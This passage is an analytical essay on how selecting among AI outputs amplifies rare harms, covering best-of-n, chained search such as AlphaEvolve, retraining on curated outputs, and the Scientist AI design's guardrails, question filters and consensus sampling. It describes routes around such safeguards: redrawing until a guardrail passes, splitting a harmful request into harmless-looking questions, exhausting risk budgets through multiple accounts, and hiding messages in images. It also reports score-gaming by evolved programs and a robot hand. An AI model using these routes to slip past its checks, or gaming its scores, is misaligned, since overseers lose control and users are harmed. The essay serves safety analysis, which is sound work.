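Training the judge on more data also helps only slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They argue that the best achievable gain grows roughly as √(ln *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. If it grew exactly that way, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase the gain by only 40%. The formula fitted the results closely, though for the smallest proxy ln *M* fitted about equally well. This experiment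 also used a reward model in place of people.

Based on these results, over-selection is a risk when the judge is weak and the user draws many answers, but redrawing doesn't always cause it. The scores rise whether or not over-selection occurs, so a user can't detect it from the scores alone.

### How much can redrawing reach?

Redrawing can be very useful even when a system rarely gives a correct answer, as long as somebody can recognize one. An answer with a probability of one in 1,000 has a 63% chance of turning up at least once in 1,000 draws. Brown and colleagues made this method prominent in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) recounts their finding that success on mathematical problems follows a power law, with the negative logarithm of the share of problems solved at least once falling as a power of the number of attempts.

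If one draw solves a problem with probability *p*, then *k* draws all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which falls exponentially with *k*. The power law comes from averaging over problems of very different difficulty. After *k* draws, the unsolved problems are mostly those with *p* below about 1/*k*, so further progress depends on how many very hard problems there are.

*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that if the density of problems near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p*ᵅ⁻¹, the unsolved share falls in proportion to 1/*k*ᵅ once *k* is large. When every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally common, *α* is 1 and the unsolved share is exactly 1/(*k* + 1), so nine draws leave 10% of problems unsolved and 99 draws leave 1%. When very hard problems are more common and *α* is 1/2, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many draws.

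Extrapolating these curves is risky. If a system solves 10% of problems with one draw each, it might have a 10% chance on every problem, in which case 100 draws would solve nearly all of them. Or it might always solve the same 10% and never solve the rest, in which case redrawing would achieve nothing. One draw per problem can't distinguish these cases. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows more generally that, without further assumptions, *n* draws per problem don't determine the success rate for more than *n* draws, even with unlimited problems.

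A test of Qwen3.8-Max on scientific computing tasks came closer to the second case. According to *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), the model solved 22.8% of the tasks in one attempt and 27.9% in at least one of three. If every attempt at every task had had a 22.8% chance of success, three attempts would have solved 54%. In 20 of the 46 groups of tasks, no attempt succeeded.

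In these figures, the system counts as successful if any draw is correct. A user benefits only if she can identify the correct draw, as an automatic checker did here.

### Rare answers that nobody selected

Unlikely answers also appear without any selection. Suppose a harmful reply has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing each time the system answers a question, and a developer tests the system with 10,000 questions. There is a 99% chance that the reply never appears in the test. If the system then answers a billion questions, the reply should appear about 1,000 times. The density ratio is still 1, because nobody has selected among the answers.

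In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predicted such failures from small tests. They estimated how likely each question was to produce a particular behaviour, such as help with dangerous chemical synthesis. The highest probability rose predictably as they tested more questions, so they could extrapolate to forecast failures for up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested.

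Redrawing is also a reason to look at questions separately, because a low average risk gives much better protection when it is spread evenly across questions. An average of one harmful reply in a million draws could mean that every question carries that same risk, or that one question in 500,000 produces the harmful reply half the time. If the risk is spread evenly, a user who wants the reply needs about a million draws. If it is concentrated in one question, a user who asks that question gets the reply after two draws on average.

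### Selecting by truth, by appeal or by a goal

The number of draws matters less than what the user is selecting for. A mathematician who redraws until a proof checker accepts a proof may discard a million attempts, which is about 20 bits of selection, but the proof she keeps is valid if the checker is sound. Like a quantilizer, she also doesn't change the relative probabilities of the answers that pass.

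Few questions have such a checker. Sriraman and Block note that direct checking is impossible in most real settings, so developers rely on learned scores. Even where a checker exists, it covers only what its designer thought to check. Redrawing makes sure that some program passes the tests, but it doesn't remove bad programs that also pass, as with the false reports of a full cinema. A correct answer can also be harmful, as working instructions for making a poison would be.

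Choosing the reply a user likes best is riskier because a reply can please for reasons unrelated to whether it is right. Choosing this way would not reduce accuracy if appeal and truth were unrelated. For the homeowner they conflict, because she wants to hear "yes" and for this wall "yes" is probably wrong.

Selection by a goal means keeping the answer that will achieve the most, as the cinema owner does when she redraws until she gets "documentary" and sends it to the newspaper. Almost all of the original worry about argmax selection returns, because she ranks answers by their effects. Her method is limited mainly by how many times she draws. Someone redrawing by hand can't realistically find a plan that the system produces once in a billion draws, but a system that maximized her ticket sales could find it directly.

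### When a crowd does the selecting

Selection can happen even if nobody redraws. Suppose twenty newspapers each ask the forecasting system once about the bank from earlier and print the answer they draw. With the forecast for a month without headlines, each has a 20% chance of printing "run", and the chance that at least one does is 99%. An alarming headline spreads faster than a calm one, so most depositors may see only "run". If they react to it as before, the chance of a run is about 94%, compared with 27% when only one newspaper printed a draw.

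Each newspaper asked only once, and every answer was a draw from the predictive distribution. Readers then selected among the answers by passing on one headline and ignoring the others. In effect, the town acted on a best-of-20 answer, scored by how alarming it was. The figures are again illustrative, and in reality some readers would see that the other newspapers disagreed. If all twenty had printed "20%", no unusual answer could have spread.

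The effect grows with the number of people asking. Suppose 100,000 people each ask for a way to lose weight, and one possible reply in a million is a dangerous diet that sounds very appealing. The chance that at least one person receives it is about 10%. If that person posts it and it becomes the version everyone shares, people who follow shared advice face about a 10% risk of getting the dangerous diet, rather than one in a million. A developer who measured replies one at a time would correctly find that the diet is extremely rare.

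Even with many users, rare answers alone would produce at most a few isolated cases here. When one of those answers spreads, one case becomes many, because the number of people who act on it no longer depends on how often the system gives it.

### Is the user the one making the choice?

A defender of drawing can reply that the preference for the thriller came entirely from the editor. She could have written "thriller" herself without asking anyone, so it seems unfair to blame a random draw for her decision. On this view, redrawing resembles consulting several doctors until one agrees with you, which people did long before chatbots existed.

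The reply is convincing in the editor's case because she understands what she is selecting, and the system adds little except an appearance of authority. That appearance can still mislead her readers, who don't know about the discarded answers, but the editor is responsible for that.

This argument is less convincing when the user can't judge what she is keeping. Suppose a treasurer asks for a loan agreement and keeps whichever draft is easiest to read. On average, one draft in 100 has a clause that lets the lender raise the interest rate at will, and those drafts are the easiest to read because they leave out two pages of protections. With a single draft, she has a 1% chance of getting the clause. The chance rises to about 10% if she compares ten drafts, and to 63% if software compares 100 for her. Neither she nor the system chose the clause, but selecting for readability made it up to 63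 times as likely.

Gao and colleagues mention a real case of this kind. People trained a simulated robotic hand by picking the video clips in which it seemed to grasp a ball, and it learned to look as though it was grasping the ball. They count this mismatch between what people pick and what they intend as a separate source of error. Their experiment can't measure this error because the gold model's preferences are correct by definition. The losses that they and later researchers report therefore leave out the mistakes human judges would make.

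So having the user choose the answer may settle who is responsible without making the outcome any safer. It offers some protection while people redraw by hand, because they make few draws, and ten draws can make a hidden flaw at most ten times as likely. That protection weakens when a program does the redrawing, because it can make many more draws, even though the treasurer has only asked it for the most readable draft.

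## What happens when many draws are chained?

A program that redraws can also build on the draws it keeps. For example, it might draw ten drafts of an email, send the best one, read the reply, and then draw ten drafts of the next email. The bounds on best-of-*n* and quantilizers cover a single selection. In a chain, each selection starts from the result of the last, so the effects of the selections can multiply.

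### How density ratios multiply

The base probability of a whole sequence of answers is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it. Selection changes each of these probabilities by its own density ratio, so the ratio for the sequence is

*r*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₖ) = *r*(*a*₁) × *r*(*a*₂ | *a*₁) × … × *r*(*a*ₖ | *a*₁, …, *a*ₖ₋₁).

Replies from other people are also part of the sequence, but they contribute a factor of 1 because nobody selects among them. Best-of-*n* caps each remaining factor at *n*, so the ratio is at most *n*ᵏ after *k* steps. For ten steps of best-of-10, that limit is ten billion.

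The chance of a harm that a single step can complete grows much more slowly. Suppose one draft in a million contains a link to a virus. Best-of-10 makes such a draft at most ten times as likely at each step, and there are ten steps, so the chance that one goes out is at most about one in ten thousand. That limit is *k* × *n* times the chance from a single plain draw. A harm that needs two particular steps can become up to *n*² times as likely, and so on up to *n*ᵏ for a harm that needs all *k* steps.

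Quantilizers follow the same pattern, with 1/*q* in place of *n*. If each step's harm depends on that step alone, the total expected harm of a chain of quantilizers is at most 1/*q* times the total for plain draws, however long the chain. For steps that affect each other, *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the corresponding policy, so the computation isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary planning.

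### Ten small nudges

Suppose software writes a lender's ten emails to a treasurer, who will sign a bad loan only if every email contains the right small nudge, such as a hint that other towns have already signed. Each draft of an email has a 10% chance of containing its nudge. For each email, the software keeps the draft that a model of the treasurer predicts will make her most favourable to the loan, and a draft with the nudge always beats one without it. These figures are illustrative.

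| Method | Drafts drawn | Chance that all ten nudges go out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One plain draw at each step | 10 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Best of 100 complete sets of emails | 1,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Best of 10 at each step | 100 | 1.4% |
| Best of 100 at each step | 1,000 | 99.97% |

A set of ten draws contains at least one nudge with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The probability of this happening in all ten sets is about 1.4%, which is 140 million times the base probability but well below the cap of ten billion times.

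Choosing among complete sets is so much weaker because one dull email makes a set fail, and the nine right nudges in it are discarded. Step-by-step selection keeps each nudge once it has found it. Redrawing each email until it has the right nudge takes ten drafts per email on average, or 100 altogether, while redrawing complete sets takes ten billion sets on average. In general, the average number of draws needed for step-by-step selection is the sum of the averages for each step, while the average number of complete sets needed to select all at once is their product. Both methods apply the same 33 bits of optimization pressure when they succeed.

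This reduction in draws depends on a score that measures partial progress. If the lock on the safe with a six-digit code clicks at each correct digit, a thief needs at most 60 tries, but if it opens only when all six are right, he may need a million. Likewise, if the software scored only whether the treasurer signs at the end, all drafts of the first email would get the same score, and picking one would be a plain draw. Counting nudges in complete sets would help only a little, since the best of 100 sets usually contains just four nudges.

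A score that detects nudges unreliably can still make the whole plan much more likely. If it raises the chance of each of the ten nudges from 10% to 20%, the plan becomes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely.

A plan whose early steps look useless is therefore hard to reach by this kind of search, unless something, such as a good predictor, can estimate where those steps lead. If the remaining emails are plain draws, the plan's chance of success is one in ten billion before the first email and one in a billion once the first nudge is in place. An honest estimate of final success rises with that step, so software can use it as a progress score to select drafts, even though the predictor has no goal involving the loan. A reviewer who reads the emails one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them, so safety checks on the Scientist AI's answers also have to deal with sequences of releases.

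### Search by sampling in AlphaEvolve

Engineers use step-by-step selection to find things that they want. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system that looks for better algorithms by repeatedly asking language models to edit programs. Each round of its loop has four steps:

1. The system picks a program from a database and puts it in a prompt, together with some earlier programs and their scores.
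2. A language model draws a change to the program.
3. Scoring code written by the user runs the changed program and measures how well it does.
4. Promising programs go back into the database, where later rounds can build on them.

The language model draws programs without having to choose the best one. Selection happens in the database, which favours high scores but also preserves some variety. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies the system to computing on encrypted data. There, only top-ranked programs that also give correct results return to the database.

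The best-known result concerns multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices. A method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49 multiplications of individual numbers, and for 56 years nobody found a comparable general method with fewer. AlphaEvolve produced a search program that found one with 48, for matrices of complex numbers. It took 15 successive changes to turn the starting program into that search program. Suppose, for illustration, that each change had a 1% chance per draw. All 15 would then appear in a single reply about once in 10³⁰ draws, while finding them one at a time would take about 1,500 draws. Novikov and colleagues report that thousands of draws are enough for AlphaEvolve.

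The score depended on both the fewest multiplications a program reached and how often it reached that number from different random starts. A change that made the program reach 49 more reliably could therefore survive, even though the program hadn't yet beaten the record.

To find out how much the feedback contributed, the researchers ran a version that always gave the language model the original program, which amounts to best-of-*n* with a very large *n*. With the same computing budget, this version did clearly worse than the full system on both matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. The full system raised the best known figure in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. Across more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%.

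All of these problems can be scored automatically, and Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't handle tasks that need manual experiments. Even for mathematics, good scores take work to design. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions.

### Is the chain better than more single draws?

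Other developers have since built open versions of AlphaEvolve. One of them, *CodeEvolve* (2025), reports matching or beating AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. But other parts of the setup may account for some of such results. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found that much simpler methods often do about as well, and it warns that apparent gains can come from expert knowledge built into the problem.

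The most direct comparison is by Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. They compared 600 recorded runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks with programs drawn independently from the task description. Earlier comparisons had usually given both sides the same number of programs. But an evolved program uses about six times as many tokens as an independent one, because its prompt contains earlier programs. When both sides were allowed the same number of tokens, evolution's advantage was at most 5% in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and method, and in one of those 12 it did slightly worse.

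The other three combinations were all on the Heilbronn problem, where the aim is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Evolution won by 23% to 28% on these. Oved and colleagues explain that this task allows a long series of improvements, so editing a good program keeps producing better ones. On the other tasks, a fresh draw is almost as good as an edit. This fits the example of the nudges, since a chain has little advantage if one draw can achieve most of the improvement.

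Chained search still has an advantage in these results. Correcting for tokens lowered evolution's average lead only from 9% to 7%. The comparison also stopped while evolution was still improving and independent drawing had nearly levelled off, so it probably understates what longer chains can do. A gain of a few percent can also be the entire goal of a search. Going from 49 multiplications to 48, for example, is an improvement of only 2%.

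Chains also spread programs that exploit flaws in the score. One task was to schedule 300 database transactions so that they finish quickly. The winning program scored 5.06 times as high as the best independent draw by scheduling only three of them, which the scoring code did not detect. When Oved and colleagues required complete schedules, the ratio fell to 1.02. In the worst run, the top 69 programs all used the same trick, and more than a third of all candidates had the score it produced. Best-of-*n* would return such a program once, but a chain also bases later programs on it.

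The trick was rare. *Evolution or Illusion?*, an earlier paper by the same group (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), found it in two of 40 runs of the method that exploited it most, so a developer who ran that method once would have had about a 5% chance of seeing it. The paper also compared many short chains with a few long ones. For one task and a small budget, one method did best with four runs of 196 steps and another with 36 runs of 22 steps. There seems to be no general rule that would let developers choose a chain length without trying several.

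### When a model learns from the answers people kept

Selection can also compound through training, without anyone setting up a search. Suppose many homeowners ask the earlier question about a wall, which the system answers "yes" 10% of the time. Each draws two answers and keeps a "yes" if they get one. Developers then train the next version on the kept answers, and it reproduces their frequencies exactly. The chance of a "yes" becomes 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If this repeats, the chance rises to 34%, 57%, 81% and 97% in the next four versions.

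After *t* rounds, the chance is 1 − 0.9 raised to the power 2ᵗ. Five rounds of choosing between two answers therefore have the same effect as choosing among 32 at once, even though each homeowner saw only two. An answer that starts with a one-in-a-million chance reaches about 65% after 20 rounds.

Something like this already happens with images. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) notes that the image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request and users pick one to enlarge. The enlarged pictures went into a public dataset that developers can train on. The paper models a user who sees *K* pictures and picks each with probability proportional to e^reward, where the reward measures how much people like the picture. One round of picking and retraining multiplies any picture's probability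 by less than *K*, a cap similar to the one for best-of-*n*.

If *K* is very large, each round multiplies a picture's weight by e^reward, so *t* rounds multiply it by e^(*t* × reward). Ferbach and colleagues show that this gives the optimal distribution for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty that weakens in proportion to 1/*t*. In the earlier example of training on ticket sales, one round raised the documentary from 12.5% to 73%. A second would raise it to 98%, even though the developers would only have trained the model to imitate its data, without giving it a reward.

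They prove that as rounds continue, the average reward approaches the highest reward the original model could produce, provided rewards have an upper limit. If the original model gives the top-scoring pictures some positive probability, the final model draws only from those, in their original proportions. The gain in each round is at least proportional to how much the rewards vary, so a model with varied output changes fastest.

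The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images, a simulated user kept 2,500, and the model trained on those. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane, the model was producing almost only airplanes after ten rounds. In another test, the reward was the classifier's confidence, whatever the class. The images still became less and less evenly spread across the classes, a side effect of the classifier being more confident about some classes than others.

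Mixing in real data limits the drift. If a share *s* of each training set consists of picked answers and the rest comes from the original distribution, no answer's density ratio can exceed

(1 − *s*) / (1 − *sK*),

as long as *s* is below 1/*K*. This follows from the same argument that Ferbach and colleagues use to bound the KL divergence. For the homeowners, with *K* = 2 and a quarter of the data picked, the limit is 1.5, and the chance of a "yes" settles at 14%. With half the data picked it settles at 32%, and with three quarters at 71%. In the CIFAR-10 test of confidence, a mixture with one-third picked images kept the classes roughly equal, while the average reward still rose before levelling off.

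Later, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reproduced the drift towards airplanes and then let malicious users influence which images were kept. Adding real images moved the model back towards the real distribution, but a limited amount was not enough to defeat the attack. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses where the model and people's tastes settle when those tastes also change in response to the model's output, and tests its results on images and short news texts. It proposes choosing the added data to steer the outcome, which gives whoever chooses the data considerable influence over both the model and people's tastes.

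### Chains in which nobody selects

If every step is a plain draw from the right distribution, every factor in the product is 1. A language model generates text this way, drawing one word or part of a word at a time, so the finished text is exactly one draw from its distribution over whole texts. The probability of all ten nudges stays at one in ten billion. A longer chain gives one-step harms more chances to occur, as having more users does, but the base distribution over sequences of that length already includes this risk.

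A trained model's probabilities are only approximately right, and their errors multiply across steps just as the effects of selection do. If a model overstates the probability of every step in some harmful sequence by 1% of its true value, the whole sequence is 2.7 times too likely after 100 steps and about 21,000 times too likely after 1,000. This is a bad case, since errors in both directions would partly cancel, but it can happen without any selection.

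The effect of chaining many draws depends largely on whether the model recovers from its mistakes. If it makes a mistake in 1% of steps and has a 50% chance of recovering at each later step, it spends about 2% of its time in error. If it never recovers, 63% of chains have gone wrong after 100 steps. The silent teacher in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues shows how recovery can fail, because each silence led the base model to predict more silence.

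Even systems with accurate probabilities can lose information if each treats the previous one's draw as evidence. Suppose a bank is unsound, but every system in a chain starts with an 80% prior that it is sound. Someone who knows the truth writes a one-line report that is right 90% of the time. The first system reads the report, updates by Bayes' rule, draws a view of the bank, and writes its own report, which matches that view 90% of the time. Each later system does the same, but reads only the previous system's report and gives it as much weight as the original. The chance of drawing the view that the bank is sound is 37% for the first system and 57% for the second. By the tenth, it is back to about 80%, the prior, and the original report has almost no effect.

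Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved in 2007 that this happens in general, as *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) recounts. Their result covers learners who share a prior, draw from their posteriors, and each learn only from the previous learner. People showed the same pattern in experiments where they passed on a relationship between two quantities. They arrived at a rising straight line within four generations, whatever data the chain began with. *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (2016) cites a simple model of language in which learners stop learning anything new after a number of rounds only slightly larger than the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

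*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) compares the process to Gibbs sampling, a standard way to sample from a complicated distribution through many small draws. The comparison holds only if learners draw their views. Suppose the systems reading about the bank always adopted the more probable view, and reports were right only 70% of the time. Even after a report of "unsound", the probability of "sound" would be 63%, so every system would call the bank sound. If the systems drew their views, the share calling it sound would still settle at 80%, so in this case drawing preserves a minority view that argmax would eliminate.

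Real networks may do worse than return to a prior. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) warns that networks trained on other networks' output can forget improbable events, a failure known as model collapse. This happens partly by chance. If an answer has a probability of one in 1,000 and the next model learns from 1,000 draws, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the answer, in which case a model that only copies frequencies will never give it again.

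This drift has no direction, as with the Pólya urn. A harmful answer that starts with a probability of one in 1,000 keeps that probability when averaged over many chains. But each chain eventually settles on a single answer, so the harmful one takes over one chain in 1,000. If users instead drew twice and kept the harmful answer whenever either draw contained it, it would take over about 80% of chains.

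Fresh data can stop the undirected drift. Ferbach and colleagues prove that a model retrained on a mixture of real data and its own unselected output converges exponentially fast to the best fit to the real data, provided it starts nearby and can represent the data closely enough. Earlier work had shown this only when the model's own output made up less than a third of the mixture. If the output is selected, however, retraining moves the model away from that best fit, even if it starts there.

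## Who chooses after the draw in the Scientist AI design?

A chain of plain draws applies no optimization pressure, but the Scientist AI also makes decisions outside its Predictor. The table collects these decisions, which Bengio and colleagues describe in different parts of their July 2026 paper.

| Decision | How the system makes it | Kind of selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which causes or arguments to consider | The Explainer proposes statements, and must include "*x* is true" if somebody claimed *x* | Draw, plus a fixed rule |
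| Whether each proposed statement is true | The Predictor's probabilities | Draw, then an average |
| Which tools or databases to consult | Written code, or a trained component that aims only to reduce the Predictor's error | Fixed rule or ranking |
| Which candidate answer to release | A written criterion in the Scaffold | Usually a ranking |
| Which self-consistent number to report | A written criterion, such as the lowest predicted harm | Ranking |
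| Whether to release the answer at all | A guardrail, which compares predicted harm with a threshold | Fixed rule |

The draws in the first two rows can still cause errors. Suppose a doctor asks whether a drug will injure a patient. One patient in ten carries a gene variant that makes the risk 30%, and for everyone else the risk is 1%, so the right answer is 3.9%. The Explainer proposes the statement "this patient carries the variant", the Predictor draws true or false, and the system averages the resulting risks over several draws. With ten draws, there is a 35% chance that the variant never comes up and the answer is 1%.

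This error is random, and more draws would shrink it. But if the Scaffold ran the calculation three times and kept the lowest figure, it would report 1% in 72% of cases, because selecting the lowest figure turns random error into a bias towards "safe".

### Written rules for every choice

Bengio and colleagues require every selection outside the Predictor to follow explicit criteria that people can audit. The criteria they accept include fit to the fixed training data, results on a fixed set of tests, how close a number comes to being self-consistent, and the Predictor's own estimates of harm. They list no score for what an answer would achieve, such as ticket sales at the arts cinema. However, they don't present the list as complete, and they leave richer agents built on the Predictor to future work.

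The Scientist AI design allows agency in the Scaffold because people can see it there. A goal in the Scaffold is a line of code that someone can read and delete, while a goal hidden in a network's weights is very hard to find. The Scaffold may search databases, run simulations, or ask an untrusted AI agent for proposals and have the Predictor check them. Allowing agency in the Scaffold is also meant to address the worry that a system without goals could not compete with agents.

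Being able to read the Scaffold's rule is a real advantage. If the Scaffold ranked films by ticket sales, an auditor would notice on the first reading. But the auditor can't tell from the rule alone what it will select, because that depends on the candidates and on the Predictor's estimates of them. "Release the candidate with the lowest predicted harm" looks unobjectionable, and Bengio and colleagues give a version of it as an example of an acceptable rule for choosing among self-consistent numbers.

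Choosing the candidate with the lowest predicted harm is also argmax selection, so the optimizer's curse applies. The curse matters more when there are more candidates. The founder in the earlier example had three self-consistent forecasts. If all three were equally harmful and the Predictor's errors were independent and normally distributed, the lowest harm estimate would be 0.85 standard deviations too low on average. That is tolerable if the errors are small. With 100 candidate molecules the bias is larger, and if the Predictor wrongly rated a dangerous molecule the safest, the rule would always release it.

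The rule also influences outcomes. If the harm is that investors lose their money, the Scaffold would tell the founder 90% rather than 10%, and her startup would probably succeed because of it. That is a preference about outcomes, though few people would object to it. Heitzig offers his smallest self-consistent set as a tie-break that involves no such preference.

### What the guardrail compares

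For each answer, the guardrail takes two estimates from the Predictor: the probability of a specified harm if the Scaffold releases the answer, and the probability if it releases nothing. It converts both into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and withholds the answer if

log-odds(harm if released) − log-odds(harm if withheld) ≥ *α*,

where *α* is a threshold that the designers set. For rare harms this limits the relative increase. With *α* = 0.1, an answer can raise the probability of harm from one in a million to about 1.1 in a million, or from 50% to about 52.5%.

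In the example of the newspaper that prints the probability of a bank run, the only self-consistent forecast was 67%. Printing it raises the chance of a run from 20% to 67%, an increase of 2.1 in log-odds. The guardrail would block it under any strict threshold, so the newspaper would get no forecast and the town would probably avoid a run. However, depositors may work out that the system withholds alarming forecasts, and then a missing forecast could start a run too. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their rule assumes withholding is the cautious option, and that cases where withholding is risky need a separate analysis.

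If the Scaffold returns nothing when the guardrail blocks an answer, the check doesn't make any answer more likely, so every density ratio is at most 1. If the Scaffold instead draws new candidates until one passes, this is rejection sampling, and the ratio can reach 1 divided by the share of candidates that pass.

Suppose every candidate would actually raise the log-odds of harm by 1, the threshold is 0.1, and the Predictor's estimates of the increase have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single candidate then has a 3.6% chance of passing. If the Scaffold may try 100 candidates, the chance that at least one passes is 97%. The guarded policy in Bengio and colleagues' safety theorem avoids this because it releases one number or nothing. But developers of a molecule-design tool would probably want it to keep trying after a rejection.

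A proposer that learns what the guardrail lets through is more dangerous than one that draws answers without that knowledge. In a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Bengio conceded that a clever agent trained separately from the guardrail could find cases that the guardrail judges wrongly, much as jailbreak prompts get chatbots to ignore their safety training. He called the fully adversarial case hopeless because no guardrail will ever be perfect.

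He named two remedies. The system can estimate how far to trust each of its answers and reject proposals when it is unsure. Developers can also train the agent and the guardrail as one network, so that training doesn't push the agent towards cases where the guardrail is unreliable. The first remedy catches only the errors that the system suspects, but a search over many candidates can also find errors in answers the system is confident about. The second seems more promising, but it doesn't help a company that wants to put a guardrail around an agent it has already trained, which is the use Bengio expects first.

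### Acceptable answers that add up

The guardrail checks each release separately, and Bengio and colleagues warn that many acceptable releases could together have a large effect. Suppose each of 100 answers raises the log-odds of a harm by just under 0.1, and the increases add up. The total is almost 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000, so a harm with a one-in-a-million probability rises to about 2%. The odds ratios multiply as they did in the chained draws, although here nobody has to select anything.

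The Scaffold can optionally include its past releases in the Predictor's input. With that history, the guardrail could block the last part of a poison recipe because the other parts are already public. It would still compare releasing the next answer with releasing nothing from then on, so the baseline includes the harm that earlier answers made possible.

The safety argument therefore has to assume a limit on the total increase in log-odds from a perfect Predictor's guarded releases. Designers have to check or assume this limit for each kind of harm and each way of using the system. They also have to show how the increases from single answers relate to the total, which is not always their sum, because two facts that are harmless separately can be dangerous together.

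If designers can establish that relation and the number of releases is limited, Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing the total among the releases. Every release could get the same small threshold, or the Scaffold could keep a running sum of the risk each release adds. They leave open whether the sum should reset after each episode and whether the threshold should change over time. They also suggest estimating the error in each predicted risk, so that the guardrail can be stricter where the Predictor is unreliable.

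Equal shares quickly become too small to use. A total of 0.5 spread over 1,000 releases allows each one 0.0005, so the Predictor would have to distinguish a risk of 1 in a million from a risk of 1.0005 in a million. A running account is more practical, since most answers would use almost none of the total. But a hostile user could use up the whole allowance and stop the system from answering anyone. Giving each user a separate allowance doesn't fully solve this, because one person could open ten accounts and get ten allowances.

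### Which questions may people ask?

The designers want to restrict questions as well as check answers. Fornasiere and colleagues hope that two limits will be enough for a safe public version. Users could ask questions only in "fact mode", the form reserved in the training data for facts rather than for what somebody said. They also could not ask how agents would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do in the user's position to make LSD. A second instance of the Scientist AI would filter out such questions, along with others whose answers are likely to cause serious harm.

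The limits would stop users from generating the fraudulent newsletter word by word, but they would also rule out a lot of ordinary help. A student could not ask how a good teacher would explain a proof, and a junior doctor could not ask what an experienced surgeon would do next.

Fornasiere and colleagues presumably mean to ban only questions that get the system to work out a skilled person's plan for the user. Read literally, the ban on questions about agents would also rule out asking which film will sell the most tickets, which depends on moviegoers, or whether there will be a bank run, which depends on depositors. It would even rule out a question they want the system to answer, whether a policy will reduce carbon emissions, because that depends on how companies and drivers respond.

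A narrower ban leaves a gap, because a user can assemble a plan from facts. The question "Does this reaction need a temperature above 50 degrees?" mentions no agent, and twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one procedure from a million. The harm filter could block such questions, but each answer adds only a little risk, so the filter has the same difficulty with sequences as the guardrail.

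Using a second instance as the filter also adds less protection than it seems to. If two independent checks each miss 1% of dangerous questions, one in 10,000 gets past both. But if both checks use the same trained network, they may miss the same questions, and the share that gets past both could stay near 1%.

### Releasing only what several models would say

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) addresses harms that nobody can detect by inspecting an answer, such as a secret message hidden in an image. Its method, consensus sampling, uses *k* independent models. At least *s* of them should be safe, but nobody has to know which ones.

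1. Pick a model at random and draw an answer from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the *k* models gives to that answer.
3. Release the answer with a probability equal to the average of the *s* smallest of these figures divided by the average of all *k*.
4. Otherwise start again. After *R* failed rounds, release nothing.

Suppose two safe models give a harmful answer probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2%, and a corrupted model gives it 90%. Drawing from a model picked at random would produce the answer 30% of the time. Step 3 accepts it about once in 200 times, so its chance of release in any round is 0.15%, the average for the two safe models.

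In general, an answer's chance of release in one round is the average of the *s* smallest probabilities the models assign it, which can't exceed its average probability among the *s* safest models. Over *R* rounds, the chance of releasing a harmful answer is therefore at most *R* times the average risk of those *s* models. This bound has the same form as the one for best-of-*n*, with the safest models as the base distribution and *R* in place of *n*. It holds however the other models behave. The main advantage over the Scientist AI's guardrail is that nobody has to define or estimate harm.

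But the method often returns no answer. It needs a majority of safe models that tend to give similar probabilities to the same answers. Kalai and colleagues measure this similarity by overlap, the sum over all answers of the smaller of two models' probabilities. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 20%, the chance of no answer after *R* rounds is at most 0.9 to the power *R*. Guaranteeing a chance below 1% takes 44 rounds, and the harm bound is then 44 times the safe models' risk. For long texts, the overlap can be tiny even between harmless models, which Kalai and colleagues call a crucial limitation.

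A test of consensus sampling used the image model Janus-Pro-7B and 30 prompts. Two sources drew ordinary images, while a third hid a made-up credit card number in each image. Picking a source at random would return an image with a hidden number a third of the time, but consensus sampling never returned one. It returned no image for 37% of prompts with one round, but always returned an image with four. This was an easy case, because the two ordinary sources had identical distributions. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of images with a hidden number could also be as high as 12%.

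Consensus sampling suits short answers better, and the Scientist AI's Predictor judges statements that are either true or false. Suppose three Predictors judge whether an answer is harmless. Two give this a probability of 1%, and a corrupted one gives it 100%. Drawing a verdict from a random one would give "harmless" 34% of the time, whereas consensus sampling with five rounds would give it about 2% of the time and give no answer 3% of the time. This requires the three to fail in different ways, which is doubtful if one organisation trains them all on the same data. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work less well against jailbreaks, since some work on many models at once. Their bound also applies to each question separately, so it doesn't address harm that builds up over many answers.

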